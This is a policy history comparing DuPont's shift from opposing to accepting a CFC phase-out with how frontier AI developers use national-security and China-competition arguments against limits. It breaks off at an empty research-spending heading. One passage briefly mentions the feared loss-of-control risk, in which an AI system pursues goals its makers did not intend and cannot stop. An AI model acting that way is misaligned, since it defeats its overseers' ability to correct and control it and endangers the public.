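# DuPont's 1988 CFC phase-out and AI companies' national-security arguments

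## CFCs, frontier AI and what is being compared

In March 1988 DuPont, an American chemical company and then the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), announced that it would stop making them. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, and until 1986 DuPont had resisted most attempts to limit them. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable AI systems have faced similar demands to accept limits on their products because of the harm they may do. They have usually cited competition with China and national security in response, although in the autumn of 2026 several of them asked for legal limits themselves. This report compares how each industry presented the issue to governments, why it did so in that way, and whether this made limits more or less likely.

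### CFCs and the ozone layer

Researchers at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them for decades under the name Freon. CFCs suited refrigerators because they were non-toxic and fairly cheap to make. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow bubbles into insulating foam and clean electronic parts. By 1974 world production had reached about 500,000 tonnes a year, and about 70% of it went into spray cans.

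A handful of large companies made most CFCs. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe's 1997 study of the company's strategy. Its rivals included Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so producers built plants near large markets.

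Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90% of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. Even there, only a few thousand molecules in every billion are ozone, according to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (Salawitch, McBride and colleagues, 2023). This small amount absorbs most of the Sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules, whose atoms then join other oxygen molecules. Other reactions break ozone down, and the amount overhead depends on the balance between production and destruction.

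CFCs upset the balance because they are so stable. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they accumulate there and winds slowly carry them up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen and a molecule of chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair off, and the chlorine is free to start again:

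Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the cycle unchanged. Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974 and calculated that a single chlorine atom could destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules. The cycle stops only when the air sinks back to the lower atmosphere and rain washes the chlorine out. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013) recounts Molina and Rowland's estimate that ozone would eventually fall by 7 to 13% if industry released a million tonnes of CFCs a year, about twice what it was then producing.

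The damage first appeared over Antarctica, where it had not been foreseen. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone there had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. The press soon called this loss the ozone hole. Ice clouds in the polar stratosphere make it far worse than the loss elsewhere. Because the chemicals last so long, the damage would outlast any ban. Salawitch and colleagues date the peak in emissions of ozone-depleting gases to 1987, but the amount of chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere did not peak until 1998.

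### The Montreal Protocol

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), each industrial country had to keep its consumption of five CFCs no higher than the 1986 level from mid-1989. The limit fell to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. Parallel limits applied to production, with a small extra allowance so that producers could supply developing countries.

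"Consumption" meant production plus imports minus exports. Governments had to weight each chemical's tonnage by its power to destroy ozone before adding up the total, so a country could cut whichever CFC it could most easily do without.

The treaty was looser than its headline 50% cut suggests. A two-thirds majority of the parties that also represented two-thirds of consumption could cancel the last step. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay compliance by ten years. But the parties had to review the limits against the scientific evidence in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and they could tighten them.

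They did so at the first opportunity, in London in June 1990. *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London*, from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), gives the new limits on CFCs as 50% of the 1986 level from 1995, 15% from 1997, and zero from 2000. The new schedule dropped the modest cut due in 1993. Developing countries kept their ten-year delay, and world production ended in 2010 apart from very small exemptions. In many uses, chemical companies replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which deplete ozone less, and then with HFCs, which do not deplete it but warm the climate.

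### Frontier AI developers and the harms at issue

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also train strong models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, using many thousands of specialised chips, until it performs well across a wide range of tasks. The same model can write a letter, repair a program or carry out a long job on a computer with little supervision. The finished model is a large file of numbers that the company owns.

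The warnings about these systems come partly from the people who build them. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The harms people fear include misuse, such as someone using AI to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) attributes a 50% estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI to Paul Christiano, then the new head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. That is his judgement, and other researchers would put the chance far lower. Nobody can yet calculate it from measured quantities, the way Molina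 and Rowland calculated ozone loss from reaction rates.

Restraint, for either industry, means a binding or voluntary limit on making, training or releasing a product because of the harm it may do. For CFCs, the limits were measured in tonnes. For AI, they could take several forms. A developer or an outside body could test a finished model for dangerous abilities and hold it back if it has them. A government could limit training, for example by requiring a licence for any model that uses more than a set amount of computing power. *AI Emergency Preparedness* notes that a bipartisan group of US senators floated this kind of licensing in 2024. Computing power is an appealing measure because regulators can count it before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Developers could also agree to slow the growth of capabilities without stopping it, which some of them now call pacing.

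### Framing, foreign rivals and national security

Framing an issue means choosing which problem to present it as. Molina and Rowland told a press conference that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 additional skin cancers a year in the United States. In 1975 a DuPont spokesman discussed CFCs in terms of an industry that contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. The framing a legislator accepted would have determined whether they thought about CFCs as a matter of public health or of jobs, even before they considered any proposals.

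The foreign-competitor argument is that limits at home only move production, or technical leadership, to rivals abroad. CFC makers could cite a real loss from the United States' 1978 ban on non-essential uses of CFCs in spray cans, which most of Europe did not adopt. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and the other American producers lost 20% of the world market as a result. The same worry could also support a treaty. According to *Clean Air Warrior*, an account by the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that sued the US government over CFCs, the Reagan administration understood that American companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone had to give the chemicals up.

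The national-security argument is that a policy must be judged by its effect on a country's power against hostile states. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes an example from Amazon, which trains AI models and sells computing power to other developers. When the US government asked for views on its AI plan in 2025, Amazon replied that the country's economic and national-security interests called for "policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets." The national-security argument differs from the argument about losing sales to foreign rivals, though the two are easy to confuse when the rival is Chinese. DuPont's most prominent rivals were British and French, and nobody thought that losing a sale to ICI weakened American defences.

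National security can also be a reason for restraint. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), military organisations came to see ozone depletion itself as a national-security risk. These organisations abandoned specifications that had required ozone-depleting chemicals and helped to develop replacements.

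Political scientists call the strongest form of security framing securitization. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe it as presenting an issue as an existential threat to something with a claim to survive, such as a state, to justify exceptional measures outside the normal rules of politics. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

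Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide to securitization theory, uses terrorism as an example. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year, but governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify suspending civil rights and continuing wars. Buzan and his co-authors were wary of securitization for this reason. Some critics respond that certain dangers, including climate change, deserve emergency treatment but do not get it.

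There are two attempts to present AI as a security threat, one supporting regulation and the other opposing it. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) treats talk of existential and systemic risk from AI as a securitizing move that mobilises political attention and regulatory resources. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes the rival move, in which the threat is a hostile state with better AI. Questions that could have several legitimate answers then become yes-or-no choices about national survival, and a rule that slows domestic companies starts to look dangerous in itself.

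People used alarming language in the ozone debate too. In 1986 David Doniger, an NRDC lawyer, warned of an emergency that would dwarf Chernobyl. But governments responded with a treaty, domestic regulation and scheduled reviews, so in the theory's terms ozone depletion remained an ordinary, if urgent, political issue.

### Limits of the comparison

Two industries are a very small sample, and people remember the CFC case partly because it ended well. Several things also changed for DuPont at nearly the same time. Scientists found the ozone hole, American regulation looked likely again, and the company had candidate substitutes to sell in place of a product that no longer earned much. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives all had to line up before governments could agree. They may well be right, but a single case in which all three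 were present cannot show that any one of them was necessary.

AI governance researchers have more often compared AI to nuclear technology than to CFCs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys this work. The part on international security is mostly about states, and covers arms races, deterrence, and keeping dangerous technology from rogue actors. The CFC case is a better guide to companies, which have to consider customers and prices, but a poor guide to military rivalry. Frontier AI involves both, so neither comparison is enough on its own.

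The products also differ in kind. A CFC is a substance that an inspector can identify and weigh as it leaves the factory, and the harm depends on the quantity released. An AI model is a general capability. A model that can find a flaw in a program for its owner to repair can also find that flaw for a thief. The closest AI equivalent to weight is the computing power used to make a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Anyone who obtains a model's parameter file can also copy it, while a rival who wants to make CFCs has to build a plant.

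A substitute, meaning a product that serves the same customers without the regulated harm, is also harder to define for AI. Chemists could look for a compound that cooled refrigerators without damaging the ozone layer. In AI, the ability that customers pay for is often the one that makes a model dangerous. DuPont also sold many other products, including nylon and Lycra, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI.

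Much of what historians know about DuPont's reasoning comes from DuPont. Maxwell and Briscoe thank its officials for their time and knowledge, and they draw on company publications and an unpublished manuscript by its former chairman, Irving Shapiro. They give more weight to profit and the threat of regulation than DuPont did in its own account, which held that science alone moved it. On some points, though, they have only the company's word, as when they report that expiring patents played no part in the decision. Andersen and colleagues write as participants in the phase-out. The evidence about AI companies' motives is thinner still. Apart from what lawsuits have disclosed, outsiders have mostly public filings and speeches, which are good evidence of what a company argued but weak evidence of why.

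## What DuPont did between 1974 and 1988

Until 1986 DuPont opposed almost every limit on CFCs. In September 1986 it came out in favour of a worldwide limit. In March 1988 it accepted that production had to end, although it gave no date and was still making CFCs in 1995. The company always attributed these changes to the state of the science, while its critics attributed them to its profits. People who study the case still disagree about who was right.

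### Opposition, 1974 to 1986

In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published their theory, DuPont invited the world's CFC manufacturers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons, as the industry then called these chemicals. DuPont noted in the invitation, which Andersen and colleagues reproduce, that nearly a billion pounds of the compounds escaped into the atmosphere every year, and called it prudent to study their effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a joint research programme, which eventually spent at least $20 million at universities and government laboratories.

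In 1974, Molina and Rowland proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere. If they were right, DuPont could lose one of its best-known products. Early in 1975, a DuPont spokesman called the evidence speculative (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Company officials asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for research to settle the matter. They reasoned that waiting would do no harm because any ozone loss would be gradual and the research would be quick.

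DuPont attached a promise to this request in a New York Times advertisement on 30 June 1975. If "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, the company wrote, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes the advertisement. Maxwell and Briscoe quote a slightly different version from the same year, in which the trigger was "credible research" and the threat had to be significant. DuPont did not specify in either version who would judge the evidence, how large the hazard had to be, or how soon production would stop. The company gave up little by making such a promise in 1975, and the wording left it to apply its own test thirteen years later.

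Others in the industry attacked the research more harshly. CFC makers paid for full-page advertisements that questioned the findings, and a trade magazine called Aerosol Age suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. According to the Greenpeace study, DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, told another trade magazine two weeks after the New York Times advertisement that the theory was "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense." That remark doesn't fit Maxwell and Briscoe's description of Shapiro as a lawyer who thought the chemical industry hurt itself by fighting every environmental law. In 1976 he had a senior vice-president, Richard Heckert, help Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) draft the Toxic Substances Control Act, which made companies test new chemicals at their own expense. But Maxwell and Briscoe's description rests partly on Shapiro's own recollections.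 He may well have both supported the Act and made the remark, since DuPont in those years supported general environmental laws while fighting particular rules on its products.

Consumers began turning away from CFC sprays before the government restricted them. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, which made household sprays, announced that it would give up CFC propellants. Other companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Nearly every American company had switched propellants by the time the 1978 ban on non-essential sprays took effect. DuPont's managers concluded that activists had distorted public opinion, and that the government had then regulated according to that opinion instead of the facts.

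By 1980, the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer. That year the EPA proposed to extend its limits on CFCs in sprays to other uses and in the end to ban the chemicals. DuPont responded by helping to found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of CFC makers and the companies that bought CFCs for refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. The Alliance argued that the science was too uncertain to justify more rules, and DuPont added that any new controls should be international.

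The industry seems to have believed its own argument in 1980. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Kevin Fay, who ran the Alliance, admitted at a 1995 congressional hearing that the industry had then expected careful research to prove the theory wrong. His admission is more believable than most company statements from the period because he was defending the science at the hearing and the admission did his members no credit.

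The industry also had some grounds for doubt in the early 1980s. An industry assessment of October 1981, published by UNEP, lists three estimates of the change in total ozone between 1970 and 1979. The University of Wisconsin estimated a rise of 0.8% (±1.35 percentage points), Princeton a rise of 1.7% (±2.0) and DuPont's own statisticians a rise of 1.0% (±1.2). None of the three groups found a fall, but each margin of error was larger than the estimated rise, so none could rule out a small one. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe remark that the industry hardly needed the Alliance by then.

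DuPont treated the lack of a measured ozone loss as a reason to wait, but the theory had never predicted a large loss by 1979. Chlorine would take decades to build up in the stratosphere, and most of the damage would come late. Both sides therefore expected a decade of flat measurements, which could not show who was right. By the time a loss was clear enough to measure, the chemicals that would cause the next several decades of damage would already be in the air.

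### Support for a limit, 1986

The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 restarted the argument over CFCs. Two months before British scientists published their findings, 34 countries agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to share research but did not limit CFCs. Andersen and colleagues report that 79 European and American environmental groups called in 1986 for a complete phase-out within ten years. Scientists did not yet know whether chlorine or some natural process had caused the hole, but Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere while it waited to find out.

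In June 1986 two DuPont employees, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began reviewing the science. Steed was a chemical physicist and the environmental manager of the division that made Freon. McFarland was an atmospheric scientist whom DuPont had hired a few years earlier. They started from production figures that the industry collected through its trade association. These showed that refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the American spray-can market, and sales would probably keep growing by several per cent a year. Steed and McFarland fed this growth into models like those in a 1985 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization. Nearly every scenario they ran produced a significant loss of ozone.

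The result undercut DuPont's case for waiting, which had relied on production staying flat. Steed and McFarland recommended that the company support holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

The EPA was asking for far more. Its officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating in the atmosphere. CFCs break down slowly, and the amount in the air stays level only when industry releases no more each year than the atmosphere destroys. If reaching that balance took an 85% cut, the atmosphere was destroying only about 15 tonnes for every 100 released, and under a freeze most of the other 85 would accumulate each year. DuPont's proposal would have slowed the accumulation without stopping it.

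DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its change of position before publishing its own. In a statement dated 26 September 1986 and signed by Joseph Glas, who ran the Freon division, DuPont maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard but conceded that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. All the models predicted a significant loss of ozone if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. Because of the uncertainty of the science, which DuPont had cited for eleven years as a reason to wait, Glas concluded that it would be prudent to limit worldwide emissions while research continued. He supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention to do so.

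Glas also wrote that with the right incentives, industry could introduce substitutes in volume within roughly five years. This statement had a larger effect than DuPont probably intended, because once the largest producer had made it, anyone in the industry would find it hard to argue that the world could not do without CFCs. The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within a decade, while DuPont's officials privately preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years.

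DuPont remained cautious through the treaty negotiations. According to the Greenpeace study, the company told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation." DuPont supported the 50% cut that governments agreed to that September, although it still thought the science justified only a limit on growth. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, officials preferred a weakened treaty to an American law that would have forced a faster phase-out.

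### February and March 1988

New evidence arrived almost as soon as governments had signed the treaty. In the autumn of 1987, a US-led expedition flew instruments into the ozone hole and found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone. *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone debate, notes that a scientific conference confirmed the findings in November. Some members of Congress were already calling for a stronger treaty.

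On 22 February 1988, Senators Robert Stafford and Dave Durenberger, both Republicans, and Max Baucus, a Democrat, wrote to DuPont and challenged it to keep its 1975 promise. Heckert, by then DuPont's chairman, replied on 4 March that the company stood by its commitment to stop production if CFCs posed a threat to health. But he wrote that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions," and that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs" to any ozone loss that scientists had observed.

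In 1988 Heckert, DuPont's chairman, quietly raised the company's standard of proof. He wanted a measurement of how much of the ozone loss CFCs had caused, whereas in 1975 the company had asked for reputable evidence of a hazard. His letter is also hard to reconcile with the Antarctic results from the previous autumn, unless he meant only ozone outside Antarctica.

The Senate voted unanimously for the Montreal Protocol that same month. On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel released the main findings of a review that NASA had organised in October 1986 with four other agencies, including the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP. NASA's *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988) reports that over 100 scientists from 12 countries took part. They re-examined nearly all the ground and satellite measurements of ozone, corrected them and recalculated the trends, as well as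 summarising published papers.

The best record came from ground stations between 30 and 64 degrees north, which cover most of the United States and Europe. The Panel removed the effects of natural cycles, including the eleven-year cycle in the Sun's output, and found that ozone over these latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% between 1969 and 1986. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2%, while most models had predicted only 0.8 to 2.0%. In the Antarctic spring, total ozone had dropped by more than half.

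The Panel was careful not to overstate the losses. It rejected earlier satellite-based reports that the world was losing about 1% of its ozone every year, because the instruments had deteriorated in orbit and researchers had corrected for this wrongly. It attributed the Antarctic loss mainly to man-made chlorine, but wrote only that the changes in the northern hemisphere might be "wholly, or in part" due to trace gases, mainly CFCs.

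McFarland and Rowland were both members of the Panel. When the findings came out, McFarland and Steed told the director of the Freon division that industry would have to almost eliminate CFC production for the stratosphere to recover. Senior managers accepted this within a week.

On 24 March, nine days after the Panel's announcement and less than three weeks after his refusal, Heckert wrote to the senators again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*, he called the Panel's report "important new information" and said that the company had decided on "an orderly transition to the total phase-out" of CFCs. DuPont also released an analysis of the treaty, in which it projected that the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century even if governments made the 50% cut in five years instead of ten.

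Heckert gave no date. In the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, Steed explained that the company still had to test alternatives for toxicity and build the plants, and hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. Glas later committed the company, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, to finish the phase-out by the turn of the century. David Doniger of the NRDC, who had argued for deeper cuts during the treaty talks, said that "a late conversion is better than no conversion at all."

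Whether DuPont kept its 1975 promise depends on how one reads it. The company had said that it was prepared to stop production, and in 1988 it announced a goal of stopping. It did, however, act sooner than the standard of evidence in Heckert's letter of 4 March would have required. The Panel did not measure how much of the northern ozone loss CFCs had caused, but it overturned two claims that Glas had relied on in 1986: that measurements showed no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years, and that models predicted no significant change for several decades.

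### Why Maxwell and Briscoe put the turning point in 1986

A Harvard Business School case study and most short accounts treat March 1988 as DuPont's sharp turning point. Maxwell and Briscoe instead call the company's 1986 decision to support international regulation "the critical moment" of the controversy and describe 1988 as an acceleration of what DuPont had already begun.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that even a freeze would push customers to look for alternatives to CFCs, because a company that makes air conditioners will not design next year's models around a chemical whose supply cannot grow. They say DuPont and the other producers understood that a worldwide cap would therefore lead in time to the end of CFCs. Mike Harris of ICI, one of DuPont's rivals, saw DuPont's later announcement in the same way, saying in 1988 that it had been clear for some time that CFCs would eventually disappear.

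The order of events also supports them. DuPont's first change came a year before governments met in Montreal, so it could affect whether there was a treaty. The Senate had already approved the treaty when DuPont made its second change, so that announcement could only help to tighten it, which it probably did in London in 1990.

But the 1986 statement doesn't mention ending production, and DuPont did not raise its research spending on substitutes to the company's normal level until 1988. Heckert's refusal on 4 March, in writing to three senators, also counts against the idea that DuPont had already decided to leave the business, since he could easily have said so. Accepting a cap and a transition of 20 to 30 years may imply an eventual exit, but it left DuPont free to sell CFCs for decades, a freedom it gave up in 1988, at least in principle.

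### After the announcement

After adopting its new policy, DuPont still opposed a faster phase-out. In January 1990, five months before governments met in London to tighten the treaty, it testified to Congress that ending production by 1 July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption," according to the Cry Wolf Project, a collection of industry predictions about the effects of regulation.

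A year later, in 1991, DuPont executives brought the head of the EPA new measurements from the Arctic and encouraged him to bring the deadline forward. President George Bush then announced that American production would stop by the end of 1995, six months before the date DuPont had called disruptive.

Even so, DuPont was still making CFCs for sale in 1995, although it had cut output by about three-quarters from the 1986 level and stopped production in Europe and Canada. The company said that the US government had asked it to continue, that customers still needed CFCs to service existing equipment, and that stopping would not significantly affect its finances. Environmental groups were more critical of the delay. The Greenpeace study cites a full-page advertisement from April 1992 in which DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible, but only in the United States and other developed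 countries.

### The dispute over motive

No single explanation accounts well for what DuPont did in both 1986 and 1988. DuPont says it followed the science, and Heckert later recalled that the company acted as soon as hard evidence appeared. DuPont told a House committee in 2007 that it had made its commitment "voluntarily and unilaterally" based on the Panel's report, more than two years before governments agreed in London to end production.

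This is well supported for 1988, because the scientific evidence changed between 4 and 24 March while the market for CFCs and the prospects for substitutes did not. McFarland's seat on the Panel helps explain how a large company could reverse itself in nine days. He was the Panel's only industry member, and he could tell his managers from direct knowledge how carefully the scientists had checked the numbers.

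The Panel must have been close to finishing its work when Heckert wrote on 4 March that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. No published record shows what McFarland, who sat on the Panel, had told his superiors by then, or what he was free to tell them. Either Heckert wrote without asking the company's best-informed scientist, or he relied strictly on the public evidence for as long as he could.

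The scientific explanation is weaker for 1986. Fay told Congress that the industry changed its view after its scientists took part in the World Meteorological Organization's assessment, and Steed and McFarland's review fits that account. But the cause of the ozone hole was still in doubt, and DuPont wrote that the uncertainties remained large and could take decades to resolve. The company had been waiting since 1974 for that kind of uncertainty to be resolved.

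Expected regulation is part of the explanation. Steed and Fay both believed in 1986 that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. The threat of regulation alone cannot have been enough, since the EPA had also proposed a ban in 1980 and DuPont had helped to set up a lobby to fight it. The ozone hole made the difference by convincing the industry that this time the EPA would go through with it. Congress was also applying pressure in March 1988. Bills to go beyond the treaty were already before it, and Baucus had scheduled hearings for the week after DuPont's announcement. At the EPA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), Thomas did not say publicly that countries must go beyond the Protocol until that September, six months after DuPont had done so. DuPont therefore moved before the EPA, but it probably went no further than the law it expected.

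DuPont's wish for credit explains how it made the 1988 announcement better than it explains the decision itself. Malloy, DuPont's vice-president for external affairs, warned his colleagues that other producers would publicly leave the business if DuPont did not. He wanted the company to speak first and get most of the praise. He had some reason to worry. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that week that Allied-Signal, the second-largest American producer, was also testing alternatives. Speaking first meant that DuPont's former allies in the Alliance, which owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that ran on CFCs, learned of the decision when everyone else did.

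DuPont denied that the senators' letter had influenced it, but the letter was widely thought to have embarrassed the company, which was proud of its environmental reputation. When DuPont officials went to the Capitol on 24 March to explain the new policy to several senators, they did not call on Stafford, who had instigated the letter.

The remaining explanation is profit. Dwight Bedsole of DuPont testified to Congress about the week of the decision, saying that "not one time that week did anyone discuss" its effect on the financial side of the business. That may be true, but his testimony covers only that week and cannot settle what the company had in mind in 1986. If Maxwell and Briscoe are right, managers saw that year that a treaty would create a market for substitutes they could sell at much higher prices than CFCs, and they had no need to discuss it again in March 1988.

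Mostafa Tolba, who led UNEP during the negotiations, said in 1990 that the chemical industry had supported the Protocol because it let companies replace CFCs, which were no longer under patent, with more profitable compounds. According to the Greenpeace study, Glas said that with regulation about to eliminate most of a $3 billion business, there was "a tremendous market potential." In The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, a Wall Street analyst said that going further than the treaty required should turn out to be a good business strategy.

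Profit explains DuPont's actions in 1986 better than its actions in March 1988, and it explains the January 1990 testimony best of all. DuPont supported a phase-out, so it was not trying only to keep selling CFCs, but it resisted a 1996 deadline, so protecting the ozone layer was not its only aim either. It wanted the change to happen at the speed at which it could bring its new products to market. INSEAD's business-school case *DuPont's Choice* (2026) still asks students why the company did not move in the early 1970s and whether it should have acted differently.

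## Substitutes and profit: why limits became acceptable to DuPont

By the mid-1980s CFCs were a small and not very profitable part of DuPont's business. Substitutes would sell for several times the price, but hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap. Limits on every producer would create customers for the substitutes, which DuPont was one of the few companies able to make. DuPont therefore had good reason to accept limits once they looked likely. But most of this was already true in 1980, when DuPont helped set up a lobby against limits, so economics cannot be the whole explanation.

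### An old product with thin margins

The patents on CFCs expired in the 1940s. After that any competent chemical company could make them, and buyers chose mainly on price. DuPont still did well for decades because its size kept its costs down.

The collapse of the American spray-can market in the 1970s left CFC producers with excess capacity. A half-idle chemical plant costs nearly as much to own as a busy one, so producers with excess capacity tend to cut prices to keep their plants running. Maxwell and Briscoe found that American CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont had to give large customers big discounts on CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two most common kinds. It cut its manufacturing costs, but not by enough, and its after-tax operating profit on CFCs was about 1.6% of sales in the second half of the 1970s and about 3% in the early 1980s.

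The CFC business was also small for DuPont. The economist Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, reports that CFCs accounted for 2.2% of the company's revenue in 1986 and 0.9% of its employees. Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, a study of corporate influence on the ozone treaties, writes that CFCs still gave DuPont a reliable, if below-average, profit. DuPont could afford to lose this business, but it had no reason to give it up without getting something in return.

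Hoechst, the largest CFC maker in West Germany, was in a similar position. CFCs brought in only 0.5% of its turnover, and it was moving from cheap bulk chemicals to more profitable specialised ones. In April 1989 it promised to stop making CFCs by 1995. Greenpeace was campaigning against the company, but Falkner notes that the campaign peaked that summer, after Hoechst had decided.

### Why substitutes could not sell without a law

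By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Heckert later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive."

If an air-conditioner maker had paid extra for a substitute, its customers would have noticed no difference, because the machine would cool no better. The ozone it saved would protect everyone equally, including people who bought from its competitors. No manufacturer had a reason to switch first, even if all of them would have been willing to switch together.

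A limit on CFCs solved this problem. Refrigerant is a small part of the price of a new refrigerator or air conditioner, so once every manufacturer had to switch, each could pay several times as much for the chemical without losing many sales. Manufacturers worried more about timing, because they did not want to scrap machines and factories that ran on CFCs. DuPont could therefore expect its customers to accept much higher prices as long as the change was gradual and applied to everyone.

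The sources disagree about how much more substitutes would cost than CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe report projections that substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as CFC-11 and CFC-12. Dugoua, relying on Edward Parson's history of the industry, puts the manufacturers' estimate at two to five times. Her figure dates from around 1981, when manufacturers abandoned their research, so they may have raised their estimates later. The difference matters because it determines whether higher prices could make up for lower sales.

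Few companies could make the substitutes, because each compound needed complicated chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. The large producers planned to concentrate on different compounds, which would limit competition between them. Developing countries wanted access to the technology, and in 1990 governments promised to help them get it but rejected any requirement that companies license it. Small producers that could make CFCs but not the substitutes would have nothing to sell in the new market.

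### How revenue can rise while tonnage falls

Suppose a company sells 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year at $1,000 a tonne. Governments then phase out CFCs, and some customers switch to pumps, water-based cleaning or recycled chemicals, leaving demand for only 40,000 tonnes of the company's substitutes. These figures and those in the table are invented.

| | Tonnes sold | Price per tonne | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
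| CFCs, no limit | 100,000 | $1,000 | $100 million |
| Substitutes at twice the price | 40,000 | $2,000 | $80 million |
| Substitutes at 5 times the price | 40,000 | $5,000 | $200 million |
| Substitutes at 10 times the price | 40,000 | $10,000 | $400 million |

At five times the old price, DuPont's revenue rises if it keeps more than a fifth of its tonnage. At twice the price, it has to keep more than half. If the prices Maxwell and Briscoe report are right, DuPont could lose most of its volume and still increase its revenue, but it could not do so at the lowest price in Dugoua's range.

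Higher revenue does not guarantee higher profit, because substitutes also cost more to make. Suppose the CFCs cost $970 a tonne to make and the substitute costs $4,000. The company used to earn $3 million a year, and at a price of $5,000 it now earns $40 million. If the new plant cost $200 million and the company needs a 10% return on it, $20 million is left. But if a competitor forces the price down to $4,300, the company earns only $12 million, which is less than the $20 million return it needs, so the plan depends on having few competitors.

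DuPont's actual expectations followed the same pattern. It assumed that foreign spray-can makers would switch from CFCs to other propellants, as American ones had, that some foam makers would also stop using CFCs, and that recycling would supply much of the existing refrigeration equipment. It expected growth to come from refrigeration and air conditioning, and higher prices to raise total revenue despite lower sales volume.

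Falkner doubts that this was a good deal for the industry. In his view, the CFC makers lost a profitable niche, paid heavily to switch, and accepted the treaty as second best after fighting regulation for over ten years. Maxwell and Briscoe, by contrast, describe a marginal business becoming a more lucrative one. The two accounts mostly differ in what they compare the substitutes with. DuPont would probably have kept selling CFCs if it could have done so without restriction or controversy. But by 1986 it faced a choice between a business that was likely to shrink under American rules and one that might grow under international rules.

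### What DuPont spent on research

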